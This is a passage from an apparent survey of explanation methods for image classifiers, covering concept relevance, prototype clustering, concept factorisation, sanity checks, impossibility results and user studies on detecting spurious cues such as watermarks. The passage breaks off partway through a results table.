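Dots in a second colour mark the second most relevant concept in a region. In the atlas of the northern flicker, "red spot" and "black eyes" dominated the head, and the two channels that respond to dots on the bird covered most of the upper body. "Red spot" also came second in part of the tail, where a red stripe would have been easy to overlook in the heatmap.

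An atlas shows which channel ranked first in a patch, but not by how much. In the earlier table, "eyes" would rank first on the head of the first picture, but the atlas would not show that the margin over fur was only 3 to 2. The user can instead list the totals for a chosen region. For a white stork, the three most relevant channels at the beak all concerned red or orange, while those on a wing concerned lines and woolly textures.

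VGG-16 labelled a picture of a man standing in water "swimming trunks", and the atlas for that picture was more worrying. The five most relevant channels responded to the upper body, skin, hair and water, but not to the trunks. Anders and colleagues had grouped heatmaps and found a cluster of men's upper bodies in the same class. CRP raises a similar suspicion from a single picture, though it can't show how many other pictures the problem affects.

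To find out, a user can search the dataset for other pictures in which a suspect channel was relevant. Achtibat and colleagues did this with a picture of a safe that had a watermark across the middle. The heatmap covered the watermark, and CRP identified the channels responsible. The pictures that activated channel 361 most contained thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, but those in which it was most relevant mostly contained written characters.

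They then switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. These channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still recognise it without them. The test used only one picture, so it doesn't establish how much the network relied on watermarks to recognise safes in general.

The search found similar watermarks in other classes that used channel 361, including "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". The marks were often so faint that people could miss them, but the channel's heatmaps showed where they were. The network also used the channel to detect a puma's whiskers and spider webs, which are valid features for recognising those classes. Deleting the channel might therefore make the network worse at recognising those classes, so Achtibat and colleagues recommend correcting only the classes with watermarks.

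SemanticLens can start such a search from the word "watermark". CRP needs only one picture with a suspicious heatmap, which helps if the user doesn't yet know what to call the cue.

There can still be too many relevant channels to examine easily. In a late layer of VGG-16 with 512 channels, it took an average of 58 channels to account for 85 percent of the evidence in favour of a prediction, and 100 to account for 95 percent. But switching off only the 14 most relevant channels lowered the network's output for the class by 85 percent, and switching off 20 lowered it by 95 percent. Most of the paper's examples show only the top five channels, so they may well leave out something important.

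### Grouping predictions by the concepts behind them

Nobody can study a hundred channels for every picture in a dataset. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, reduce the work by looking for typical combinations of channels. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), lists each channel's total relevance for each prediction, then sorts the lists from all training pictures in a class into groups.

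This removes SpRAy's difficulty with cues that change position. If one channel detects a watermark in two pictures and its total relevance is 50 in both, the distance between the two lists is zero, wherever the watermark lies. The portrait and landscape groups of watermarked horse pictures would probably merge under this comparison.

A disadvantage of adding up relevance over positions is that it loses the information about where the relevance lay. SpRAy found the padding around aeroplane pictures because the relevance lay along the edges. If the same channels respond to blue padding and to real blue sky, PCX could put both into one group. The two methods therefore suit different faults, and there is good reason to run both.

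To form the groups, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to each class. This treats the lists as a cloud of points made up of several overlapping clusters:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Here ν is the list for one prediction, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of the class that belongs to cluster *i*. The cluster's centre is $\mu_i$, and $\Sigma_i$ describes its spread, including which channels tend to rise and fall together. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way the model uses concepts to predict the class. Because a centre is an average of many predictions, it has no picture of its own, so PCX displays the training picture closest to it.

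A new prediction can then be compared with its nearest prototype by subtraction:

$$\Delta = \nu - \mu_i$$

Suppose the prototype for flamingos has a relevance of 4 for feathers, 4 for red and 1 for water, and a new picture has 4, 1 and 4. The differences are 0, −3 and 3, so the network relied on red less than usual and on water more. Dreyer and colleagues describe a real picture with this pattern, in which a rather pale flamingo is surrounded by a lot of water. An ordinary explanation would list feathers, red and water without showing that the balance was unusual.

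They also tested whether relevance describes a prediction better than activation does. They took groups of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, calculated a prototype for each class, and assigned new pictures to the closest prototype. With relevance, the assignment was right 56.4 percent of the time for VGG-16, 66.5 percent for a ResNet and 71.3 percent for EfficientNet. With average activations, the figures were 24.8, 41.6 and 36.1 percent. Guessing would give 12.5 percent. Some of this advantage may come from how relevance is calculated, because it starts from the score of a particular class and activations don't. However, prototypes made from activations were more stable when the researchers changed the training pictures.

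The prototypes revealed several problems in ImageNet. Some contained the wrong objects, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". Others paired dogs with tennis balls, or white wolves with fences. For "carton", the prototype's most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark, which Anders and colleagues had also found in this class. A group of atypical predictions came from pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used the cat's features as evidence for "carton". Both the typical predictions and the outliers are therefore worth examining.

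PCX can also flag pictures that don't belong to any of the network's classes, since the lists for those pictures should fit every cluster badly. For networks trained on bird species, it separated birds from unrelated pictures with an average score of 98.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best of three established methods scored 92.0. Measuring only the distance to the nearest prototype scored 97.1, so modelling the spread of the clusters added little here. On ImageNet and a dataset of small photographs, one of the established methods did slightly better than PCX.

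The failures can be informative too. VGG-16 labelled one blurry picture from an unrelated dataset "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted it as typical of that class. Blur was the most relevant concept in both the picture and the prototype. Many training pictures of Windsor ties were low-resolution, and the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie.

A user has to choose the number of prototypes. More of them give a finer description, but the results change more from one sample of pictures to another. Small groups are especially difficult because, with 512 channels, the spread of a single cluster has 131,328 separate values to estimate. Even a class in ImageNet has little more than a thousand pictures, and groups of ten, like those in Delzer and Bender's tests, would be far too small for a reliable estimate. A person also still has to interpret each prototype, as with SpRAy's clusters.

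### Concepts made of several channels

CRP and PCX usually treat each channel as one concept. If a channel is polysemantic, or if several channels represent a concept together, a channel's share of the relevance does not match the relevance of a single concept. CRP can also use other directions in a layer, but it does not find those directions itself.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find such directions by factoring a layer's activations. They take the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cut them into smaller crops. For each crop, they record the average activation of every channel. These averages form a table *A* with one row per crop and one column per channel. The method then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close as possible to *A*:

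$$\min_{U \ge 0,\, W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^\top\|^2$$

Each column of *W* is a concept, written as a combination of channels, and each row of *U* lists how strongly each concept is present in one crop. Suppose one concept is (2, 0, 1) across three channels and another is (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains the first concept at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. The third channel is part of both concepts. A method that gives each channel only one name would miss this overlap.

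The numbers in *U* and *W* cannot be negative, so concepts can only add to each other, not cancel out. Each concept therefore tends to involve few channels, and each crop few concepts. A crop can still contain several concepts, whereas ACE, the earlier method that clusters image segments, puts each segment in only one group.

The choice of layer affects which concepts appear, because a network gradually merges different features of a class in layers closer to the output. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops in which it is strongest and factors their activations from an earlier layer. For example, one confusing concept for "parachute" split into several more specific ones.

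To measure importance, CRAFT varies the strengths of the concepts and uses total Sobol indices, a standard tool for finding out which inputs drive a result:

$$S_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid u_{\text{others}})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

The numerator is how much the class score *y* varies with concept *k* when all the other concepts are held fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. The denominator is the total variation in the score.

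This captures some of what a heatmap loses when features work together. Suppose the rider and the horse are each visible half of the time in the three models of a riding scene that had identical Shapley values. In the model that adds them, each has an index of 0.5, and the two sum to 1. In the model that needs both and the model that needs only one, each has an index of about 0.67. A sum above 1 shows that the concepts interact, but not whether the network needs both or only one.

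CRAFT can also produce a heatmap for each concept. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap didn't explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt, which often appears in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people wear when they clear snow. The network had apparently treated the astronaut's suit as ski trousers. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the names people gave the concepts after looking at example crops.

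### Fixing the names in advance

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal et al., 2026) reverses the order by starting with the names. In its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a language model suggests 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To estimate where each concept appears, LAD draws a small red circle at one position in the picture, uses CLIP to measure how well the marked picture matches the concept's name, and repeats this across a grid, typically of 7 by 7 positions.

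The results form a fixed table *S*, with one row per position and one column per name. LAD has to learn only the combination of channels that goes with each name:

$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\bar{A} - SW^\top\|^2$$

Here $\bar{A}$ contains the network's activations at every position. CRAFT fits both tables and a person then names the result, while LAD fits the activations using the names it is given. For a new picture, LAD keeps *W* fixed and uses the activations to compute how strongly each concept is present at each position.

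Akash and colleagues compared LAD with CRAFT and two other factoring methods, ICE and FACE. FACE also adjusts its concepts so that the network's predictions stay the same. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are put back, and the deletion score measures how far it falls as they are removed. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, Places365 | Deletion, Places365 |
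|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

The ImageNet figures cover 500 classes, and Places365 is a collection of scenes. LAD did best on insertion and FACE on deletion, so adding names did little harm to performance on these measures. When the researchers removed the names by letting LAD learn *S* as well, insertion fell only to 0.942 but deletion fell to 0.507. They conclude that the names guide the method towards directions the network uses.

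These scores measure the effect of adding or removing a direction, so they don't test whether its name is right. Relabelling "tuning pegs" as "guitar strap" afterwards wouldn't change them. A more informative control would fit the method with words unrelated to the class. If those words did equally well, the benefit would come from fixing the table rather than from the language.

LAD also reports a "contribution" for each named concept, but this isn't a share of the class score:

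$$\hat{c}_k = \frac{\|\hat{S}_k\|\,\|W_k\|}{\sum_j \|\hat{S}_j\|\,\|W_j\|}$$

where $\hat{S}_k$ contains the strengths of concept *k* in the picture and $W_k$ is its combination of channels. The formula measures how much of the reconstructed activations the concept accounts for. If grass accounts for half of them and the last layer of the network ignores grass, its contribution is still 50 percent. In CRP, a channel that has no effect on the class score gets no relevance.

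LAD's deletion score varied widely on medical images. For retinal photographs it was 0.954, well ahead of FACE at 0.863. For skin lesions it was only 0.418, though still better than CRAFT and FACE. The named concepts lay mostly on the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin, so removing them left the evidence inside the lesion untouched.

On a vision transformer, the deletion score was 0.02. That figure is partly an artefact, because the network's prediction comes from a separate token that kept its original information when the researchers removed concepts from the image patches. The concept maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and the one for "cold blooded" covered the rocks and water around a crocodile. The vocabulary is also a problem, because it includes concepts like "cold blooded" that aren't visible in a photograph.

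Like other methods that start from a list of names, LAD can miss a cue that isn't on the list. The language model listed useful background concepts, such as "crowd in the background" for basketball, but it would be much less likely to list Chinese characters as a concept for "carton".

Kuroki and Yamasaki also take names from a vision-language model, but CE-FAM, their method for representing a concept by several channels, doesn't factor the activations. It adds a small branch to the classifier and trains it to turn the classifier's activations into CLIP's embedding of the same picture. The classifier itself stays unchanged. The branch can then score how well any word fits the picture:

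$$S^t = h(z) \cdot E(t)$$

Here *z* contains the average activations from several layers, *h* is the branch, and *E(t)* is CLIP's embedding of the word *t*. Like Grad-CAM, CE-FAM locates the concept by weighting each channel's activation map by how much the channel affects the word's score, then adding up the weighted maps. Training doesn't require a fixed list of words.

CE-FAM also works better on vision transformers than naming single channels does. Kuroki and Yamasaki counted a region as a hit if its score was more than halfway from a random region's score to that of the region people had labelled. On a transformer, CE-FAM's first choice was a hit 19.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for CLIP-Dissect, though it still missed about four times out of five.

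To estimate how much a concept contributed to a prediction, CE-FAM takes the 20 channels most important for the concept, replaces their activations one by one with the layer's average, and tracks how far the class score falls. In one example, ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and when the researchers covered the yellow regions, the network gave the right answer. This is better evidence than the contribution alone because it shows that changing the image changed the prediction as expected.

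They had no known correct contributions to compare with, so they could judge their results only by examples like this one. The branch also inherits CLIP's weaknesses, including a tendency to focus on whatever is most prominent in a picture and miss finer details. The contributions also can't be added up. If "fish" and "scales" depend on the same channels, and replacing those channels lowers the score by 4, each concept gets the full 4. CRP avoids this by counting each channel's relevance only once, but a person still has to work out whether the channel stands for fish, scales or both.

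## How can a meta-explanation be tested, and does it help people?

A meta-explanation can be wrong because its input heatmaps don't describe the model or because the step that combines them adds errors. Even a correct meta-explanation is of little use if people misread it.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for attribution methods. One replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output down to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so heatmaps that describe the network should change. The other test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on them. This network got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right, but only by memorising them, and it could only guess on new pictures. Its heatmaps should therefore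 differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This version of the gradient method discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its map of a small bird hardly changed even when every weight was random. An edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network, produced similar pictures. An outline of the bird looks like a sensible explanation, so this fault is hard to notice by eye.

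Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, had mixed results. Once the top layers were random, the pattern of positive and negative relevance bore no relation to the original, but the bird was still visible if the researchers ignored the signs. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the shapes in the picture show through whatever the network does. The same applies to LRP's ε rule in networks that set negative values to zero and add no constants, because there it gives the same result as the simpler method.

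In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP, which several of them had helped to develop. They blurred parts of images and measured how well each method's scores matched the change in the network's output. LRP and Guided Backpropagation clearly did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, whereas the randomisation test had ranked them the other way round.

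They gave two reasons for the conflict. The first is that noise does well in the randomisation test. The test compares heatmaps from before and after with a similarity measure that includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. For two identical maps the factor is 1. For two maps of unrelated noise the covariance is 0, so with variances of 0.1 and a *C* of 0.001 the factor is about 0.005. The test counts this as a large change, which is a good result, although neither map contains any information. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so part of their success may come from this.

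The second reason is that a correct heatmap should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do. When Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper part of VGG-16, the LRP maps kept much of their structure, and the lake stayed irrelevant. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry signals past a randomised layer, so even the class scores stayed correlated with the originals.

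*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. On pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked the correct object and passed.

A method can therefore fail the randomisation test and still be useful, and noise can pass it. But the point about lower layers doesn't fully explain why Guided Backpropagation failed, since its maps stayed the same even when the lower layers were random too.

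### What relevance scores leave undecided

A user often wants to know how a model would respond to a change, for example whether making a watermark slightly fainter would affect its output at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can't guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

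The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

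The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose its value is 1, the baseline is 0, and three models all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness forces the input's score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in every case, but the models respond differently to a small increase:

| Output between 0 and 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
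| Rises to 1.5 at 0.75, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Reaches 1 at 0.5, then stays there | 1 | No effect |

The proof does the same for models with many inputs. It assumes that the inputs vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a family so rich that a model's behaviour near the picture puts almost no limit on its behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet this condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the picture and any desired score, there is a model that has both.

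In statistical terms, the result is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a model that responds to the watermark, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of clearing one that doesn't. If a rule based on these scores is guaranteed to detect at least 80 percent of the models that respond to the watermark, it can't be guaranteed to clear more than 20 percent of those that don't, which is no better than flagging each model at random with 80 percent probability.

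This is a worst case over all possible models, and trained networks are not arbitrary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They retrained ten networks per dataset, took 20 examples and varied one feature at a time. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture) and LIME all performed close to guessing. But these image tests changed single pixels, which rarely matter much to an image classifier, so they provide little evidence about the total relevance of a whole rider or watermark.

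The theorem also applies to groups of features, so it still holds when relevance is added up over an object. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), however, proves that scores for groups can represent some very simple functions of correlated features that scores for individual features can't. It uses this result to motivate networks that learn their own feature groups, which is different from adding up an existing heatmap over outlines.

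LRP is not one of the methods Bilodeau and colleagues name, and its heatmaps depend on a network's weights as well as its outputs. But conservation alone doesn't prevent the same problem. In the example with one input, any version of LRP that conserves the whole score must also assign a relevance of 1 in all three cases. LRP divides the current score among the inputs, so the relevance it assigns to an input doesn't predict how the score would change if that input changed.

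Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. The case against the horse classifier relied on this kind of evidence, which researchers got by removing and adding the watermark, so the theorem doesn't weaken it.

### Heatmaps that someone has falsified

A model's developer may also want its heatmaps to mislead. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone can alter a classifier so that its heatmaps show almost any chosen pattern while its predictions stay nearly the same. In the paper's image experiments, the heatmaps took the shape of the number 42, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The falsified heatmaps included ones made with gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

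This is possible because training determines a model's behaviour only on realistic pictures. Most small changes to the pixels produce pictures that never occur in the data, and heatmaps are often sensitive to how the model would respond to those. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real pictures vary. This made the maps much harder to falsify, but estimating those directions took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one dataset of small photographs. The researchers say doing the same for a dataset like ImageNet would be challenging.

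### Which errors averaging removes

An average over many images can correct some of these faults. Suppose a method measures the relevance of one region or channel in *n* pictures. The error of the average is

$$\bar{R} - R_{\text{true}} = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

where *b* is the part of the error that is the same in every picture and $e_i$ is a random part that averages zero. If the random part has a standard deviation of 3 and is independent from picture to picture, then averaging over 100 pictures reduces it to 0.3. The shared part stays exactly as large as before.

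Noise in gradient maps is mostly random, but some errors are shared across images. Guided Backpropagation tends to trace edges, and a black baseline removes relevance from dark pixels. The falsified heatmaps are an extreme case of shared error, because the altered models produced the chosen pattern, a 42, across a whole test set. Averaging these heatmaps would make the 42 clearer, and SpRAy would probably group them into one tidy cluster.

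Clustering can also make an attribution method's error look like a strategy the model uses. If the method goes wrong only on pictures with dark backgrounds, the heatmaps for those pictures may form a separate cluster. Editing the supposed cue in the pictures can expose the error, because the model's output would not change.

Retraining causes another kind of variation. If fur and hooves appear together in almost every picture of a class, one network may rely mainly on fur and an equally accurate one on hooves. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the program Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Because the two networks rely on different features, a ranking that stays the same after retraining is wrong for at least one of them. An explanation can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features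 unranked.

The paper recommends averaging the scores over many retrained models, which gives interchangeable features equal credit. Averaging over pictures can't do this, since all the pictures go through the same model. But the average over models describes what training tends to produce, so it is less useful for checking the one model a hospital is about to install.

### The choice of labelled pictures

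Combining the evidence adds choices that have nothing to do with the model. Three clusters fitted the horse heatmaps about as well as four, and in Delzer and Bender's work, whether a cue formed a group depended on the choice of layer. A user can repeat an analysis with other settings and see which groups persist. The labelled pictures used to name concepts are harder to vary, because few such datasets exist.

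Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much these pictures matter. They used two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one network, a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Both datasets are parts of Broden, the collection that Network Dissection uses.

When researchers used Network Dissection to name 123 of the network's units with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, 60 units got very different names. One unit was named "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers checked whether these units responded to both concepts, but the score for the other dataset's concept was usually below the method's threshold of 0.04.

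The concept activation vectors used in TCAV differed just as much. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", the researchers calculated one vector from each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, but each pair had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, which means they were almost at right angles. One possible cause is that the concepts appear alongside different things and at different rates in the two datasets. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of ADE20k pictures.

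Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts in a picture. For ice hockey arenas, the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Pascal probably lacked more relevant labels, so the method used whatever labels correlated with the answer. A user who saw only the Pascal explanation might instead suspect a Clever Hans strategy. The researchers advise choosing labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data.

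They also questioned whether the network could be using some of these concepts. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that a network finds a toilet easier to recognise than a bathroom. To test this, they trained simple classifiers for the concepts on the features of an existing network and scored them with a version of average precision that adjusts for how common each concept is. Bathrooms scored 43.3 percent, while toilets scored 39.9, showers 18.8 and bathtubs 11.1. Across all concepts in Broden the median was 7.6 percent, compared with 37.5 for the scene classes.

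Part of this gap may come from the test, because the network had learned the scene classes directly and from far more pictures than the concept classifiers were trained on. Still, if a concept is barely detectable in a network's features, an explanation that relies on it needs more support than a correlation.

### Concept vectors that point the wrong way

A vector can detect a concept accurately and still point in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) traced this to the linear classifier that TCAV uses. The classifier is trained to separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and it uses any signal that helps, including signals unrelated to the concept.

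Suppose a layer has two channels and a concept adds 1 to the first. Something unrelated, such as brightness, raises or lowers both channels by the same random amount. The concept's true direction is (1, 0). To cancel the brightness, the best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Suppose also that the class score depends only on the second channel, with a gradient of (0, 1), so the concept has no effect on it. With the true direction, TCAV's sensitivity is correctly 0, but with the classifier's direction it is −1, as if the concept counted against the class.

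Pahde and colleagues propose a different vector:

$$v \propto \sum_x (a(x) - \bar{a})(t(x) - \bar{t})$$

*a(x)* is the picture's list of activations, and *t(x)* is its label, which is 1 if the picture contains the concept and −1 if it doesn't. The bars mark averages. The formula amounts to subtracting the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. In the example, the random brightness averages out and the result is (1, 0).

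They tested this on networks where they knew the true direction because they could add or remove the concept in the same picture. In one dataset, they put a timestamp on 1 percent of the melanoma pictures. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the new vector was closer to the true direction than the usual vector, although the usual one better separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The new vector therefore suits TCAV and repairs such as ClArC, which need the right direction, while the usual one suits a detector.

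The benefit for repairs varied between networks. In VGG-16, 62 percent of the relevance lay on the timestamp before the repair. A repair with the usual kind of vector reduced this to 55 percent, and one with the new vector reduced it to 26 percent. In an EfficientNet, the share fell only from 55 to 52 percent with the new vector. In a ResNet-18, accuracy on pictures with timestamps rose from 54 to 73 percent, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84 to 76 percent.

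The new vector solves only some of the problems with example pictures. Random brightness averages out because it is unrelated to the concept. But if all the striped pictures also show grass, the difference between the averages includes the grass, and no formula can separate the stripes from the grass without other examples.

### Inserting and deleting concepts

The most direct way to test a suspected cue is to edit the picture, as with the watermark. This works well for cues that a person can add or remove cleanly. For something like the texture of fur, researchers more often edit the activations inside the network.

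Methods such as CRAFT and LAD make these edits simple because they express a layer's activations as a sum of concepts, which researchers can insert or delete in order of importance.

Insertion tests whether a few concepts are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. If a model recognises a riding scene only when both the rider and the horse are present, inserting the rider alone restores none of the score, and deleting the rider removes all of it. If either one is enough for the model, inserting the rider restores the whole score, and deleting only the rider changes nothing. Someone who ran only the deletion test on this second model would conclude that the rider was irrelevant.

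Before either test, the concepts together must reproduce the network's predictions. Akash and colleagues checked this for four methods. On ImageNet, predictions from activations rebuilt from the concepts matched the network's own at least 97.6 percent of the time. But this doesn't show that a method has found the right concepts or ranked them correctly. ICE matched 99.7 percent of the predictions and still did far worse than the other three methods on deletion.

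A high score on these tests is good evidence that the network uses the directions a method has found. But removing a concept can produce activations unlike those of any real picture, and the network's output may fall because these activations are unusual. One control is to remove random directions of the same size and see whether the output falls as far. Neither test checks whether a concept's name, such as "pointy ears", is correct. To check that, an experimenter would have to change the ears in the picture and see whether the concept's strength changes with them.

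To test a cluster of heatmaps, a researcher has to decide what its pictures have in common, then add that cue to other pictures and remove it from the cluster's own, because the cluster has no direction to delete. The editing tests on the aeroplane padding used this method, and they worked because someone had first interpreted the cluster correctly.

### Planting a cue that the user doesn't suspect

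All of these tests start with a suspicion about which cue a network uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations help when the user has no such suspicion. They planted cues in training pictures so that they knew which cue each network used, then checked whether explanations revealed it.

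The cues were a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The pictures were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on pictures of children before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned a cue, the researchers calculated

$$\text{SC} = P\big(\hat{y}(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \,\big|\, \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

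where *j* is the class that goes with the cue, $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's answer for a picture without the cue, and $\hat{y}(x_{\text{cue}})$ is its answer once the cue has been added. If adding the tag changes the answer to "before puberty" in 900 of 1,000 pictures, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores for all cues and classes were below 0.1.

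They then made three comparisons. The first simulated a user who knows the cue, and measured whether a spurious network's heatmaps highlighted the cue in pictures that contained it. The heatmaps did so for the tag and the stripes, but less reliably for the blur, which is harder to see. TCAV showed the same pattern.

In the second comparison, the user doesn't know the cue and has only pictures without it. If a spurious network's explanations of these pictures look like a normal network's, the user gets no warning. None of the methods could conclusively reveal the problem. Cues with a fixed position can be exceptions. In the experiment with a white marker on automobile pictures, Grad-CAM's brightest point usually stayed in the marker's corner even when the marker was missing.

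The third comparison tested for false alarms. The researchers showed normal networks pictures with the cue and found that heatmaps could mark it even though these networks didn't use it. This may be because a tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, which some methods highlight whatever the network does. A heatmap that highlights a watermark therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it.

These results cover heatmaps and TCAV but not clustering, which has the advantage that the user doesn't have to know which pictures contain the cue. SpRAy analyses a whole dataset, so those pictures are included. It revealed the aeroplane padding, which the researchers had overlooked in individual heatmaps. But Delzer and Bender's tests with complex cues and very small groups suggest that this advantage has limits.

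*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Success probably depends heavily on whether the user has any pictures that contain the cue.

### Can people find a planted cue?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants examined a classifier of dog breeds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. The study covered SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, a list of the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, and predictions without an explanation. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on misleading cues.

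Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that the model relied on a planted cue. With the warning, only TCAV helped, and only for cues that were visible in the pictures. This result favours concept-based explanations, but perhaps simply because TCAV displays the name of the suspected cue next to a score, while people reading a heatmap have to find the cue and judge how brightly it is highlighted.

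Achtibat and colleagues compared CRP with heatmaps more directly in September 2022. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet pictures, and one network learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pictures with the border and explanations of the predictions, and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction. Five groups of 25 people each saw explanations from one method: CRP, LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The CRP group saw heatmaps for individual channels and example pictures that showed what each channel detects.

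| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time. CRP was significantly better than all four alternatives, including LRP, the method it extends. But people using CRP still blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

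The published margins of error are probably too small. The margin for CRP's 89.1 percent is 2.4 points, about what 175 independent answers would give, but the answers came from only 25 people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. Achtibat and colleagues also write that they chose this number of people to make the differences significant. If they chose it after seeing some of the results, the significance tests are too favourable.

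It is also unclear which part of the explanation helped, because CRP adds both separate heatmaps and example pictures, and no group saw ordinary heatmaps with example pictures. A few examples of black borders might have been enough to draw attention to the cue.

Participants knew from the start that the border was the suspected cue. The study therefore supports the same conclusion as the warned group's results in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, that concepts can help people confirm a visible cue they already suspect. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future studies test participants without this prior knowledge.

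### Can people use concepts to predict the model?

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 people a more general task. Participants saw pictures of scenes and had to work out which of four classes the model had predicted. Three groups had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they could see in the picture, and a formula turned the ticks into a score for each class. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

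| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
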